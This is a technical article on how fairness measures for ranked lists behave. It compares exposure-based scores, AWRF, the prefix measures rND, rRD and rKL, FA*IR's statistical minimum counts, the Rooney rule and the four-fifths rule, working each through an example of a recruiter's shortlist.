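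A harder problem is that the relevance scores may be biased. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevance is known, but warn that in practice a model has to estimate it, possibly from biased data. If a model rates women at 0.5 when they are really as suitable as the men, disparate treatment will count half the men's exposure as the women's fair share, and disparate impact will move the crossover from 6 to as much as 16, so the audit will repeat the error it was supposed to detect. Raj and Ekstrand add that many datasets have no relevance score for some items, and that the usual practice of counting those items as irrelevant is itself biased.

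For this reason, plain exposure difference is worth reporting next to either of the measures that use relevance. If a list looks unfair on exposure but fair after the correction for relevance, its apparent fairness depends entirely on the relevance scores, which an auditor can then check.

### What each list costs the searcher

The two lists are equally useful to the recruiter if all candidates are equally relevant. When relevance differs, Singh and Joachims measure the loss in usefulness as the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of the best possible ranking minus that of the fair ranking.

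Suppose every protected candidate is less relevant than the others by the same amount d, and the others have a relevance of 1. The DCG of a list is then

W − d × E

where E is again the protected group's sum of weights. The cost to the searcher is d times the group's exposure. With d = 0.1 and six places, the one-at-top list costs 0.10 out of 3.30, or 3.0 per cent, and the many-lower list costs 0.12, or 3.6 per cent. Whichever list gives the group more exposure also costs the searcher more, and the crossover is at the same length. In this case nobody can argue for one list because it is both fairer by exposure and cheaper.

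The lists do differ in the DCG they lose per unit of exposure if the protected candidates differ in relevance. With a woman of relevance 1 at the top, the one-at-top list loses no DCG. Placing three women of relevance 0.5 in the bottom half lowers DCG by 0.59, or 18 per cent, and gives them together only 0.17 more exposure than the single woman at the top has. Some versions of DCG count a relevance of 0.5 as 0.41, which raises the loss to 21 per cent.

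How much a fairness constraint reduces the DCG depends mainly on the gap in relevance between the groups. In the example with six applicants whose relevance differs by at most 0.05, requiring equal average exposure reduced the DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or by 0.4 per cent. The solution is a random choice between two rankings, so the exposure is equal only on average. Singh and Joachims then lowered the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03. The solution stayed the same because equal exposure does not depend on relevance. Calculated from their figures, the loss in DCG would be between 20 and 24 per cent.

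In their test on 25 news articles from two sources, constraints that take account of relevance reduced ranking quality less. Equal exposure reduced it the most, disparate impact less, and disparate treatment hardly at all, because the ranking by relevance already came close to satisfying it. One small set of articles isn't enough to establish that this order holds elsewhere. A constraint can also have little effect on quality because it requires little change to the ranking.

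Singh and Joachims leave open how much loss of usefulness to the searcher is acceptable. They contrast a search for a particular library book with a search for job candidates, who may have a stronger claim to attention than books do. DCG also assumes that the searcher looks at more than the first result. An employer who interviews only the first person on the list loses half the value if that person has a relevance of 0.5, and loses nothing if less relevant candidates fill places four to six.

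Finally, the calculated loss is only as accurate as the relevance scores. If the three women with scores of 0.5 are as suitable as the men, the 18 per cent loss in the example is not real.

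## Measures that compare the list with a target share

Exposure difference keeps rising as women get more exposure, even when they already have more than their share of the population. Other common measures score a list by its distance from a target share, in either direction. A list can therefore score worse for having too many women or for ranking them too high, which reverses some of the results for the list with one woman at the top and the list with many lower down.

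The best-known measures of this kind are attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which uses exposure, and the prefix measures rND, rRD and rKL, which count the candidates in the first k places.

### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Sapiezynski and colleagues proposed the idea behind AWRF in their study of attention curves, and Raj and Ekstrand later gave it this name. AWRF divides each group's exposure in the list by the list's total weight to get the group's exposure share. For the women in the recruiter's two lists, these shares are 0.30 and 0.36. AWRF then measures the distance between the exposure share and a chosen target share, often the group's share of the population.

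Schumacher and colleagues use a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the pair of exposure shares, q the pair of target shares and m the average of the two pairs, then

AWRF = 1 − ½ × [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)], where D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. An AWRF of 1 means the list matches the target exactly.

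For the six-place one-at-top list, suppose women make up a tenth of the population. Then p is (0.303, 0.697), q is (0.1, 0.9) and m is (0.201, 0.799). The two divergences are 0.041 and 0.054, which average 0.048, so AWRF is 1 − 0.048 = 0.952.

Raj and Ekstrand define AWRF as the distance, without subtracting it from 1, so 0 is their fairest score. Published scores can be compared directly only when the papers use the same version.

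AWRF is closely related to exposure difference. If s is the women's exposure share, t their share of the population, W the total weight of the list, and P and Q the numbers of women and men in the population, then

exposure difference = W × (1/P + 1/Q) × (s − t).

Everything before the last bracket is the same for two lists of equal length from the same population. Exposure difference therefore ranks the lists by s − t, while AWRF ranks them by |s − t|.

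### How the target changes the winner

With logarithmic weights, the two lists have these exposure shares and AWRF scores:

| List length | Share, one-at-top | Share, many-lower | AWRF at target 0.1, one-at-top | AWRF at target 0.1, many-lower | AWRF at target 0.5, one-at-top | AWRF at target 0.5, many-lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.776 | **0.915** | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.913 | **0.926** | **0.991** | 0.986 |
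| 6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | **0.952** | 0.930 | 0.971 | **0.984** |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.35 | **0.980** | 0.932 | 0.937 | **0.984** |

At a target of 0.1, the many-lower list scores better at two and four places, and the one-at-top list scores better from six places on. Exposure difference gives the opposite result in each case. All the shares in the table are above 0.1, so the list that gives women less exposure is closer to the target and scores better.

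With a target of 0.5, AWRF agrees with exposure difference for lists of four or more places, because women's share of exposure is below the target in both lists and the list that gives them more exposure is closer to it. With only two places, the lists tie because the women's shares, 0.61 and 0.39, are equally far from 0.5. If women are more than half of the population, the tie disappears and AWRF agrees with exposure difference at every length.

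A target between the two shares is less predictable. For each length there is a dividing target at which the lists tie:

| List length | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing target | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

If the target is above the dividing value, the list with more exposure scores better. This is the one-at-top list at two and four places and the many-lower list from six places on. With a target of 0.3, the many-lower list scores better at two and four places, the one-at-top list at six and eight (only slightly better at eight), and the many-lower list again from ten on.

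The one-at-top list can even get an almost perfect score. If the only woman in a list of 34 people is in first place, she has 10.05 per cent of the total exposure, so with a target of 0.1 the list's AWRF is 1.000 to three decimal places.

#### The proof that AWRF fails the deepness threshold

Schumacher and colleagues use a target of 0.1 in their Theorem 10 to show that AWRF lacks the fairness version of the deepness threshold. As the one-at-top list gets longer, the woman's exposure share falls towards 0 and AWRF falls towards 0.948. The many-lower list scores less than 0.94 whenever N is above 5,000, so it stays below the one-at-top list.

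The proof does not cover shorter lists, but their plot correctly suggests that the one-at-top list scores higher from six places on. The women's exposure share in the many-lower list is never below 0.351, so that list's AWRF never exceeds 0.932. The one-at-top list's AWRF is never below 0.948 from six places on.

The deepness threshold has to hold for every population, so a single counterexample means a measure fails it. But the result depends heavily on the size of the group. In extremely long lists, women's share of exposure approaches 0 in the one-at-top list and 0.5 in the many-lower list, and the target share at which AWRF switches between the two approaches 0.17. AWRF therefore prefers the many-lower list in long enough lists if women are more than about 17 per cent of the population. The closeness threshold is harder to meet, because AWRF prefers the one-at-top list at two places only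 if women are in the majority.

For a recruitment site, the AWRF result for its own target share is more useful than the overall finding that AWRF fails both thresholds. On a site with equal numbers of men and women, AWRF misses the closeness threshold only because of a tie at two places. If a tenth of the engineers on the site are women, AWRF and exposure difference give opposite results at every list length.

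#### Other distances and other targets

Raj and Ekstrand's experiments used a simpler distance, the plain difference between the exposure share and the target. By this distance, the two lists tie when the target is halfway between their exposure shares. The choice of distance makes almost no difference in short lists, but it can in long ones. In a list of 100, the women's exposure share is 0.05 in the one-at-top list and 0.38 in the many-lower list. With a target of 0.2, the one-at-top list is closer by plain difference (0.15 compared with 0.18), but the many-lower list has the higher AWRF under Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.970 compared with 0.959). This is because the divergence penalises a fall from 0.2 to 0.05 more than a rise from 0.2 to 0.38.

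Researchers also choose the target. Raj and Ekstrand calculated AWRF once with the groups' shares in the full dataset and once with equal shares. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), which describes a later round of the fair-ranking competition, uses the average of each group's share of the documents relevant to the query and its share of the world population. If a group accounts for a tenth of the relevant documents and half of the world population, its target is 0.3.

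With six places, the one-at-top list scores better at a target of 0.1 and at the averaged target of 0.3, but the many-lower list scores better at 0.5. With ten places, the many-lower list scores better at the averaged target too. Whoever sets the target can therefore decide the result without changing the ranking. Auditors should explain why they chose their target and show the result for any other defensible target.

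The competition multiplies AWRF by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which measures relevance, to get a final score, and *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses the same product to compare systems that reorder search results with and without a reasoning step. With six places and a target of 0.1, the one-at-top list's AWRF is only 2.4 per cent higher than the many-lower list's. The many-lower list would therefore get the higher final score if its nDCG were slightly more than 2.4 per cent higher than the one-at-top list's.

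### Checking the share at several cut-offs

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed three measures that compare the list with a target at several cut-offs, usually 10, 20, 30 and so on. For each cut-off k, a measure calculates how far the composition of the first k places is from the target. It then adds up the distances, giving later cut-offs less weight.

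The measures differ in the distance they use:

- **rND** (normalised discounted difference) uses the absolute difference between the protected group's share of the prefix and its target share.
- **rRD** (normalised discounted ratio) uses the absolute difference between the ratio of protected to other candidates in the prefix and the target ratio. If either number in a ratio is 0, the ratio counts as 0.
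- **rKL** (normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence) uses the divergence D between the two compositions. Unlike the other two, it also works with more than two groups.

Yang and Stoyanovich divide each total by the highest total that any order of the same candidates could produce, so 0 is the fairest and 1 the least fair. Schumacher and colleagues subtract the result from 1 so that higher values are fairer, and replace the original weight, 1/log₂(k), with 1/log₂(k + 1). The examples below use Schumacher and colleagues' version.

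#### How normalisation reverses the result

Take lists of 20 candidates with a target of 0.3 and cut-offs at 10 and 20, where the weights are 0.289 and 0.228. The one-at-top list has one woman in the first ten places and one in all twenty, so her group's shares are 0.10 and 0.05. The many-lower list has no women in the first ten and ten in all twenty, for shares of 0 and 0.50. The raw rND penalties are

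- one-at-top: 0.289 × |0.10 − 0.30| + 0.228 × |0.05 − 0.30| = 0.115
- many-lower: 0.289 × |0 − 0.30| + 0.228 × |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.132

The list with one protected candidate at the top has the smaller penalty. But the measure then divides each penalty by the largest penalty possible for that list's own candidates, and this maximum is very different for the two lists.

With one woman and nineteen men, the worst order puts the woman in the bottom half and has a penalty of 0.144. The one-at-top list has 80 per cent of that penalty and scores 0.20. With ten women and ten men, the worst order puts all the women in the top half, because an all-female prefix is 0.70 from the target, and has a penalty of 0.248. The many-lower list has 53 per cent of that penalty and scores 0.47, so it now scores higher than the one-at-top list.

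The same reversal happens with the other two measures:

| Measure | Raw penalty, one-at-top | Raw penalty, many-lower | Worst case, one-at-top | Worst case, many-lower | Score, one-at-top | Score, many-lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rND | **0.115** | 0.132 | 0.144 | 0.248 | 0.20 | **0.47** |
| rRD | **0.177** | 0.254 | 0.209 | 2.608 | 0.15 | **0.90** |
| rKL | **0.114** | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.531 | 0.47 | **0.67** |

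(Bold marks the better list. For raw penalties, lower is better.)

The many-lower list gets its higher score because ranking its ten women much higher would have scored as even less fair. This is a strange reason to rate a list with all its women at the bottom as fair. The effect is largest for rRD, where the worst case has nine women and one man in the top ten, a ratio of 9 compared with a target of 0.43. With ten women and no men, the ratio is set to 0, the same as with no women.

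Normalisation can also favour the one-at-top list. With a target of 0.5, the raw rND penalty is 0.218 for the one-at-top list and 0.145 for the many-lower list, so the many-lower list does better before normalisation. But that list has all its women at the bottom, and at this target no other order of its candidates has a higher penalty. Its normalised score is therefore 0, below the one-at-top list's 0.12.

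Dividing by the worst case makes sense for a full ranking, where every possible order has the same candidates. Retrieved lists can contain different candidates, so dividing by the worst case compares them with different standards. A divisor that depends only on length, such as the sum of the weights at the cut-offs, would keep the order of the raw penalties. Anyone who uses these measures on retrieved lists should at least report the raw penalties too.

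The divisor is also hard to calculate when some candidates' groups are unknown, as Raj and Ekstrand note. They left the prefix measures out of their experiments because of this and other problems with unusual cases.

#### Which target the software uses

In Yang and Stoyanovich's original version, the target is the protected group's share of the list itself. This causes no problem in a full ranking, where the list is the population, but in retrieval it hides how many women are missing. The list of 20 with one woman at the top would have a target of 0.05, and the list with many women lower down would have a target of 0.50.

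Both lists then get the worst possible rND score with cut-offs at 10 and 20. In one list, the ten women are in the lowest possible positions. In the other, the only woman among 20 candidates gets the same score in first place as in last, because the share of women in the top ten is 0.05 away from the target whether or not she is included. Schumacher and colleagues avoid this particular tie by using the population share as the target.

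#### What happens between cut-offs

A candidate who moves up without crossing a cut-off doesn't change the score. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) calculates rKL at cut-offs of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, so the woman in first place could move to fiftieth and the score would stay the same. These cut-offs may suit a study of long document lists, but an auditor couldn't use them to assess a ranking for a recruiter who reads ten names.

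Short lists are also a problem if the first cut-off is at 10. A list of six has no cut-off, so the sum is empty and, as Raj and Ekstrand point out, the list counts as perfectly fair. A list of exactly ten has one cut-off, at the end, where the order no longer matters. If the target is the population share, the list's penalty then equals the worst possible penalty for that list, so it scores 0 in any order. The exception is a list whose composition matches the target, for which the score is 0 divided by 0.

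LinkedIn's version of rKL, usually called NDKL, removes these blind spots by placing a cut-off after every candidate. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes the measure.

A prefix measure can still disagree with AWRF about the same two lists. For the six-place lists, with a target of 0.5, logarithmic weights and a cut-off after each place, the weighted divergences add up to 1.35 for the one-at-top list and 2.22 for the many-lower list, so the one-at-top list counts as fairer. Under AWRF, the many-lower list counts as fairer at this length and target. AWRF adds all exposure into one total, so women in places four to six can partly make up for their absence higher up. A prefix measure penalizes the many-lower list for its first three prefixes, which contain no women, and nothing further down removes that penalty.

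This difference is useful for checking a system trained on one of the measures. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) re-examines a method that chooses each item in a ranking to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. NDKL measures almost the same quantity, so a good score is expected. The study adds AWRF as a second measure because AWRF combines exposure differently.

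### Why the prefix measures fail both fairness thresholds

Schumacher and colleagues plot the prefix measures with a target of 0.3. In these plots, the many-lower list scores at least as high as the one-at-top list at two places, so none of the three measures has the fairness version of the closeness threshold.

A calculation with a cut-off after each place shows why. If the woman is first, the first prefix is 100 per cent female, 0.70 away from the target. If the man is first, it is 0.30 away. After two places, both lists have the same share of women. Under rND, the list scores 0 with the woman first and 0.48 with the man first. Under rKL, the scores are 0 and 0.67. Under rRD, both orders score 0, because the measure sets the ratio to 0 for a prefix with no men, as it does for one with no women.

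For deepness, their Theorem 1 uses a population that is 80 per cent female and a single cut-off halfway down the list. The top half of the many-lower list contains no women, which is as far from 80 per cent as possible, so the list scores 0. The one-at-top list has one woman in its top half, so it scores slightly higher, however long the lists are.

This argument is correct for rND and rKL but fails for rRD at 20 places. The target ratio of women to men is 4, so a top half without women is 4 away from it. But with ten women available, a top half of nine women and one man has a ratio of 9, which is 5 away. The many-lower list is therefore no longer the worst case and scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.20, while the one-at-top list scores 0.03. The many-lower list also scores higher at every greater length in this example, as the deepness threshold requires.

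The theorem's conclusion still holds for rRD with a different cut-off. If the only cut-off is at the end of the list, order can't affect the penalty, so both lists score 0 at every length. This tie doesn't meet the threshold, because the many-lower list has to win.

Both counterexamples use unusual cut-offs, which the definition of the measures allows. They rule out a general guarantee but do not show how the measures behave with cut-offs at every tenth place. For lists of 20 with cut-offs at 10 and 20, the many-lower list has the higher rND score at most targets below about 0.46, and the one-at-top list has the higher score at every target above that. The one-at-top list also scores higher in a narrow range from about 0.09 to 0.11, close to the one woman's 10 per cent share of the first ten places.

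### When a minority at the bottom scores well

Schumacher and colleagues also tested full rankings. They compared placing the whole protected group first with placing it last, in rankings of 20 to 500 people of whom 30 per cent were protected. In almost all cases, rND, rRD and rKL gave the higher score to the ranking with the protected group last, and AWRF consistently did too. (The captions of the relevant plots swap the two labels. In the paper's text, "last" means that the protected group is at the bottom.)

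In a ranking of 100 people, 30 of them women, putting all the women last gives them 22 per cent of the exposure, 8 points below the target of 30 per cent. Putting them all first gives them 44 per cent, 14 points above the target. AWRF is 0.994 with the women last and 0.985 with the women first. Someone who knew only that 1 is the best score could easily take 0.994 as evidence that women were treated well, although that ranking puts every woman below every man.

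The prefix measures spread the scores out more but have the same bias. With ten women among the 100 people and a cut-off at every tenth place, rND is 0 if the women come first and 0.63 if they come last. A small group's share can be far above its target but not far below it, because the share can't go below 0. Schumacher and colleagues advise caution where the minority already faces discrimination, which is where people are most likely to use a fairness measure.

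Calculating the same measure for the two extreme orders and a few hundred random ones makes such scores easier to interpret. If the order with all the women last scores 0.994, a site's score of 0.995 is not reassuring.

In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) model a group's advantage as a number that steadily raises or lowers its members' chances of appearing near the top. Under this assumption, they prove that for full rankings, rND, rRD, rKL and a measure based on exposure all reach their fairest value at the same point, and that reducing unfairness on one reduces it on the others. The measures still differ in how severe their scores are, especially when one group is a large majority.

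This result is consistent with the disagreements described above. Kuhlman and colleagues take the absolute value of the exposure difference, so their exposure measure also treats an excess as unfair. They also keep the candidates fixed, whereas the one-at-top and many-lower lists contain different numbers of women. Their result concerns averages over many rankings, and their proof assumes a gradual pattern that neither list follows.

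### A defect or a different idea of fairness

The fairness thresholds are based on the assumption that giving the protected group more is never worse, whereas AWRF and the prefix measures are based on the idea that a list should reflect a population. Zehlike and colleagues describe the prefix measures as a form of proportional representation in which proportionality matters more at higher ranks. By this standard, a list that gives half its places to a group that makes up a tenth of the population is disproportionate, and the designers of these measures intended such a list to receive a worse score.

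This view is most convincing when there are several groups, none with a special claim. If a search returns articles about different continents, more exposure for one continent means less for the others, and it would be arbitrary to count only one continent's gains. Raj and Ekstrand recommend AWRF for single rankings largely because it can handle several groups and items that belong partly to more than one group. Schumacher and colleagues considered only two groups, one of them protected.

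Schumacher and colleagues say that a measure doesn't need all their properties to suit a given use, as do Lutz and colleagues in their conference slides. They also mention a practical reason for penalising both directions. A system can only be trained directly on a fairness score if the fairest value is the highest or lowest possible. For example, a system trained to maximise exposure difference would put every woman above every man and then keep adding women.

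But some of the failures come from faults in the formulas, not from proportional representation, and these faults can determine which list wins. Proportional representation doesn't require dividing by each list's own worst case, or treating a ratio with no men as if it were a ratio with no women.

Losing the direction of an imbalance is a more serious problem. When the target is equal shares, for example, NDKL gives the same score whether men or women are under-represented by a given amount. Yang and Stoyanovich applied their measures to nearly 7,000 records of criminal defendants, 51 per cent of them Black. Ranking the defendants by predicted risk of reoffending gave an rND of 0.44, where 0 is fairest. That number doesn't show which group was concentrated at the top, which is the worst position in a ranking by risk. An auditor needs to know the direction before deciding whether anything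 should change.

The choice of population used to set the target also matters. Suppose women are 30 per cent of a database, and a site produces many two-place lists, each with one woman and one equally suitable man. If the man is always first, women get 39 per cent of the exposure, already more than their 30 per cent target. AWRF therefore scores these lists higher than lists with the woman first, even though every woman on them is ranked below a man who is no more suitable. Alternating who comes first would move women's average share further from the target, to 50 per cent.

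Whether that is fair depends on whether the site owes fairness to women in the database as a group or to the people on each list. One way to deal with both is to use the population share as the target for how many women get onto the lists, and women's share of each list as the target for how much exposure they get there. Using only the second target would miss the exclusion of women from the lists, since a list with one woman in twenty would have an exposure target of 5 per cent.

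An organisation concerned only that women might get too little can make a simple change to AWRF and count shortfalls but ignore any excess. With a target of 0.5, the one-at-top list scores better on this one-sided version at two and four places, and the many-lower list scores better from six on, so the measure meets both fairness thresholds for that population. With a target of 0.1, the lists score the same up to 34 places because both reach the target, and the many-lower list scores better from 36 on. The measure still fails the closeness threshold because of these ties, but it no longer penalises a list for having too many women.

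An organisation that also wants to limit excess can keep the usual AWRF and publish the signed gap, s − t, next to it. For the six-place lists with a target of 0.1, that gap is +0.20 with one woman at the top and +0.26 with three lower down. Readers can then see that the list with three women scored worse because it gave women more exposure, and decide whether that should count against it.

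## Rules that count candidates at each list length

Under most of the scores so far, one part of a list can make up for a shortfall in another. A minimum-count rule sets the fewest protected candidates allowed in the first k places, for every k, and a list fails if it falls short at any k. The rule needs no position weights, and extra protected candidates never count against a list.

### Minimum counts from coin flips

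Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, derive the minimum counts from a statistical test. They imagine filling the list by flipping a weighted coin for each place. With probability p, the place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise to the best remaining candidate from the other group. The number of protected candidates in the first k places then follows a binomial distribution. The first k places fail the test if the probability of a count that low or lower is at most α, the significance level, which they set to 0.1.

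If the target share p is 0.3, the coin puts no women in the first six places 11.8 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). This is more than 10 per cent, so a list that starts with six men passes. For seven places the chance is 8.2 per cent, so the rule requires a woman by place 7. The chance of one woman or none is 11.3 per cent in the first eleven places and 8.5 per cent in the first twelve, so the rule requires a second woman by place 12.

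| Target share | First protected candidate by place | Second by place | Third by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

With a target of 0.3, the one-at-top list and the many-lower list both pass at every length up to ten. At twelve places, the one-at-top list fails because it has no second woman. The many-lower list passes because its first woman is in seventh place, the latest place the rule allows. At fourteen places, the many-lower list also fails because its first seven candidates are men. Both lists fail at every greater length.

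Zehlike and colleagues collected search results from XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, a search for economists returned a woman followed by nine men. A search for copywriters also returned one woman in the top ten, in seventh place. Both lists pass with a target of 0.3, so first and seventh place count equally under the rule. With a target of 0.4, the economist list fails because it has no second woman by ninth place, and the copywriter list fails because its first five candidates are men.

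### Correcting for many tests

A fair list of twenty, filled by tossing the coin, can fail at any of its twenty prefixes. In a list of ten, the only requirement is at least one woman by place 7, and a fair list fails 8.2 per cent of the time. The second requirement raises the overall failure rate to 12.4 per cent for a list of twelve, and the third raises it to 15.8 per cent for a list of twenty. An auditor who assumes a 10 per cent error rate would therefore reject more fair lists of these longer lengths than expected.

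FA*IR corrects for this by testing every prefix at a stricter level, chosen so that a fair list has probability α of failing at least one test. For a target of 0.3, the corrected level is 0.022 in a list of 100 and 0.0103 in a list of 1,000. The published table has no value for a list of 40, presumably because the counts are whole numbers, so the failure rate changes in jumps and may never equal exactly 10 per cent. Using the largest level that keeps the failure rate at or below 10 per cent would supply the missing value.

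This correction changes which of the two lists passes. In a list of twelve places, the second woman need not appear until place 13, so the one-at-top list now passes. In a list of fourteen places, the first woman may appear in eighth place, where she is in the many-lower list.

| Rule with a target of 0.3 | Both lists pass | Only many-lower passes | Both lists fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2 to 10 | 12 | 14 and up |
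| Corrected for the length of the list | 2 to 12 | 14 | 16 and up |

The correction also weakens the rule near the top of long lists. At a level of 0.022, a list of 100 can pass with ten men at the top, so a recruiter who reads only the first ten names might see no women. The correction should therefore use the number of names people read, which may be much smaller than the number the software returns.

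### Using the test as a score

The test can also produce a score, which Zehlike and colleagues define as the largest α at which a list passes. Without the correction, the one-at-top list's score is the probability that the coin gives at most one woman in 2N places, and the many-lower list's score is the probability that it gives none in the first N. With six places and a target of 0.3, the one-at-top list scores 0.42 and the many-lower list scores 0.34. The correction would change these values but not which list scores higher.

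At two places the scores are 1 − p² and 1 − p, so the one-at-top list always wins. As the lists get longer, its score shrinks faster, and the many-lower list takes over for good at a length that depends on the target:

| Target share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length from which many-lower wins | 26 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

This score therefore meets both fairness thresholds at any target. The dependence on the target also makes sense, because only one woman among twenty candidates is unremarkable if women are a tenth of the population, but suggests that something has gone wrong if they are half. A pass or fail at one fixed α hides this pattern, since both lists pass at most of the short lengths and fail at the long ones.

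### Repairing a list that fails

FA*IR includes a method for building a list that passes. The software fills the places from the top, each time taking the best remaining candidate from either group. If that would break a minimum, it takes the best remaining protected candidate instead. Each group stays in its original order. If the original ranking puts women low, the method moves them up only as far as the rule requires.

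Zehlike and colleagues tested this on several datasets, including scores from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. From about 18,000 people, they selected the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk, as might be done to choose people for reduced sentences. With a target of 0.5, the share of African Americans in the list rose from 25 to 46 per cent. Ranking quality (nDCG) fell only from 1 to 0.986, but the largest drop for any one person was 319 places.

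The share reached only 46 per cent because the test allows any shortfall that chance could explain. A "minimum proportion" of 0.5 therefore does not guarantee half the places. The loss of quality was small, but that figure may be unreliable because it is calculated from the same risk scores that critics accuse of racial bias.

### More than one protected group

Applying the rule separately to each group can create requirements that no list can meet. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten loan applicants. Young white people and older Black people are protected groups, each with a target of 0.3. If the first six places go to older white applicants, the rule requires an applicant from each protected group in seventh place. Giving that place to a young white applicant pushes the older Black applicant from ninth place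 to tenth.

Merging the groups under a target of 0.6 doesn't solve the problem. If the credit scores understate young people's creditworthiness more, the software will meet the joint minimum mostly with older Black applicants, and the young white applicants will stay at the bottom. The 2022 method replaces the coin with a weighted die that has one side for each group. Many sets of counts can then pass, so the software stores them as a tree instead of a single row of minimums. The method can also treat a combination, such as young Black applicants, as a separate group.

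### When the pool is small

Coin tosses keep the chance of selecting a protected applicant fixed, but in a real pool that chance changes as applicants are selected. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues therefore replace the coin tosses with draws from the actual pool, without replacement. In their conference example, three of the ten applicants are protected, so the chance of drawing a protected applicant starts at 3 in 10. After one protected and one other applicant have been drawn, it is 2 in 8. The number of protected applicants in the first k places then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which varies less than the binomial and so leads to stricter minimums.

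If the pool has 20 people, six of them women, and there is no correction for multiple tests, the first woman has to appear by place 6 instead of 7, the second by 10 instead of 12 and the third by 13 instead of 16. Only the many-lower list then passes at ten places, and both lists fail at twelve. A longer many-lower list would need more than six women. In a pool of 100 with 30 women, the first woman has to appear by place 7, as under the coin.

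The corrected level is hard to calculate exactly for draws without replacement, so the software estimates it by randomly shuffling the pool many times. About 1.5 million shuffles are enough to estimate the probabilities to within 0.001. The fairness score is the share of these shuffles that are at least as extreme as the observed order.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried the method on three cohorts at an elite university, with students ranked by grades and α = 0.1:

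- In a cohort of 56 students, 58 per cent came from poorer families, but they were under-represented nearly everywhere except at the very top. The score was 4.11 per cent, so the ranking failed. It also failed the binomial version, by a smaller margin.
- In another cohort, 32 per cent came from poorer families and appeared roughly in proportion throughout. Both versions gave scores above 70 per cent.
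- In the last, women were over-represented, and roughly the bottom 30 per cent of the ranking consisted only of men. The score was 1.68 per cent, so the ranking failed, but the binomial version passed it.

The third result reflects a real difference between the methods. Under random draws from a fixed pool, too many women in the top 70 per cent means too few in the bottom 30, so a two-sided test of one part also tests the other. The binomial version does not link the two parts in this way. But a low score shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the order. If one group earned better grades, a ranking that reported everyone's grades correctly would still fail, and the test does not show whether that ranking should change.

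The choice between the versions depends mostly on the share of the pool that the list takes, because the two distributions start to differ noticeably once that share exceeds about a tenth. The hypergeometric version is needed for 12 finalists chosen from 40 applicants, but the coin-toss version is accurate enough for a recruiter who views 106 of 180,000 CVs.

The hypergeometric version also allows a target above the group's share of the pool. If women are 30 per cent of applicants and the target is 50 per cent, each woman gets 2.33 times a man's chance of being drawn. First place goes to a woman half the time, and the expected share of women drifts back towards 30 per cent as the pool empties. A coin set to 50 per cent would use up the women early and leave only men at the bottom.

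### A minimum for the whole shortlist

Many employers use a simpler rule that applies only to the complete shortlist. The Rooney rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002, required a team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies later adopted versions that also cover women. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) notes that the league raised the minimum to two in 2020, and generalises the rule to any minimum number.

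With a minimum of one, both lists pass at every length. With a minimum of two, the list with one woman at the top always fails, while the list with many women lower down passes at lengths of four or more. Neither minimum prevents an employer from putting the required candidates last, so a minimum of one also allows five men followed by one woman, which is worse for women than either list.

Critics object that the rule may bring in weaker candidates. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when the rule raises the finalists' expected total potential and when it lowers it. In their model, potential follows the same distribution in both groups, with a few people far better than the rest. A committee sees the true potential of majority candidates but divides that of minority candidates by a bias factor β, then picks the k who look best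 as finalists. If all of them come from the majority, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked one with the best minority candidate.

With two finalists and many applicants, the rule raises expected quality only when β is above a certain value. Suppose one candidate in 100 has at least ten times the minimum potential (δ = 1 in the formula). If the groups are equally large, β has to be above about 1.85, which means the committee sees minority candidates as having at most a little over half their true potential. With 30 minority applicants for every 70 others, β has to be above about 3.5. With fewer than one minority applicant for every four others, no amount of bias is enough, because the best person in a small group is on average weaker than the second best in a much larger one.

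These values depend heavily on how rare outstanding candidates are. The model leaves out what happens after the interviews and any change in the committee's views from meeting more minority candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for a large pool, increasing the number of finalists never turns the rule from helpful to harmful. Their result concerns the quality of the shortlist, and an employer may have fairness reasons to accept a small loss in quality.

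### Comparing selection rates

American employers more often face a test based on ratios, the four-fifths rule, which compares the share of each race, sex or ethnic group that an employer selects (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a neutral-looking procedure works against that group.

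Suppose 30 women and 70 men apply and six people make the shortlist. The one-at-top list includes 1 of the 30 women and 5 of the 70 men, and the many-lower list includes 3 women and 3 men.

| Women on the shortlist | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-at-top) | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 5.7% | 0.86 |
| 3 (many-lower) | 10.0% | 4.3% | 0.43 |

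Because the rule protects both sexes, the list with one woman at the top has too few women, and the list with many women lower down has too few men. A six-name shortlist passes only if it has exactly two women, in any order.

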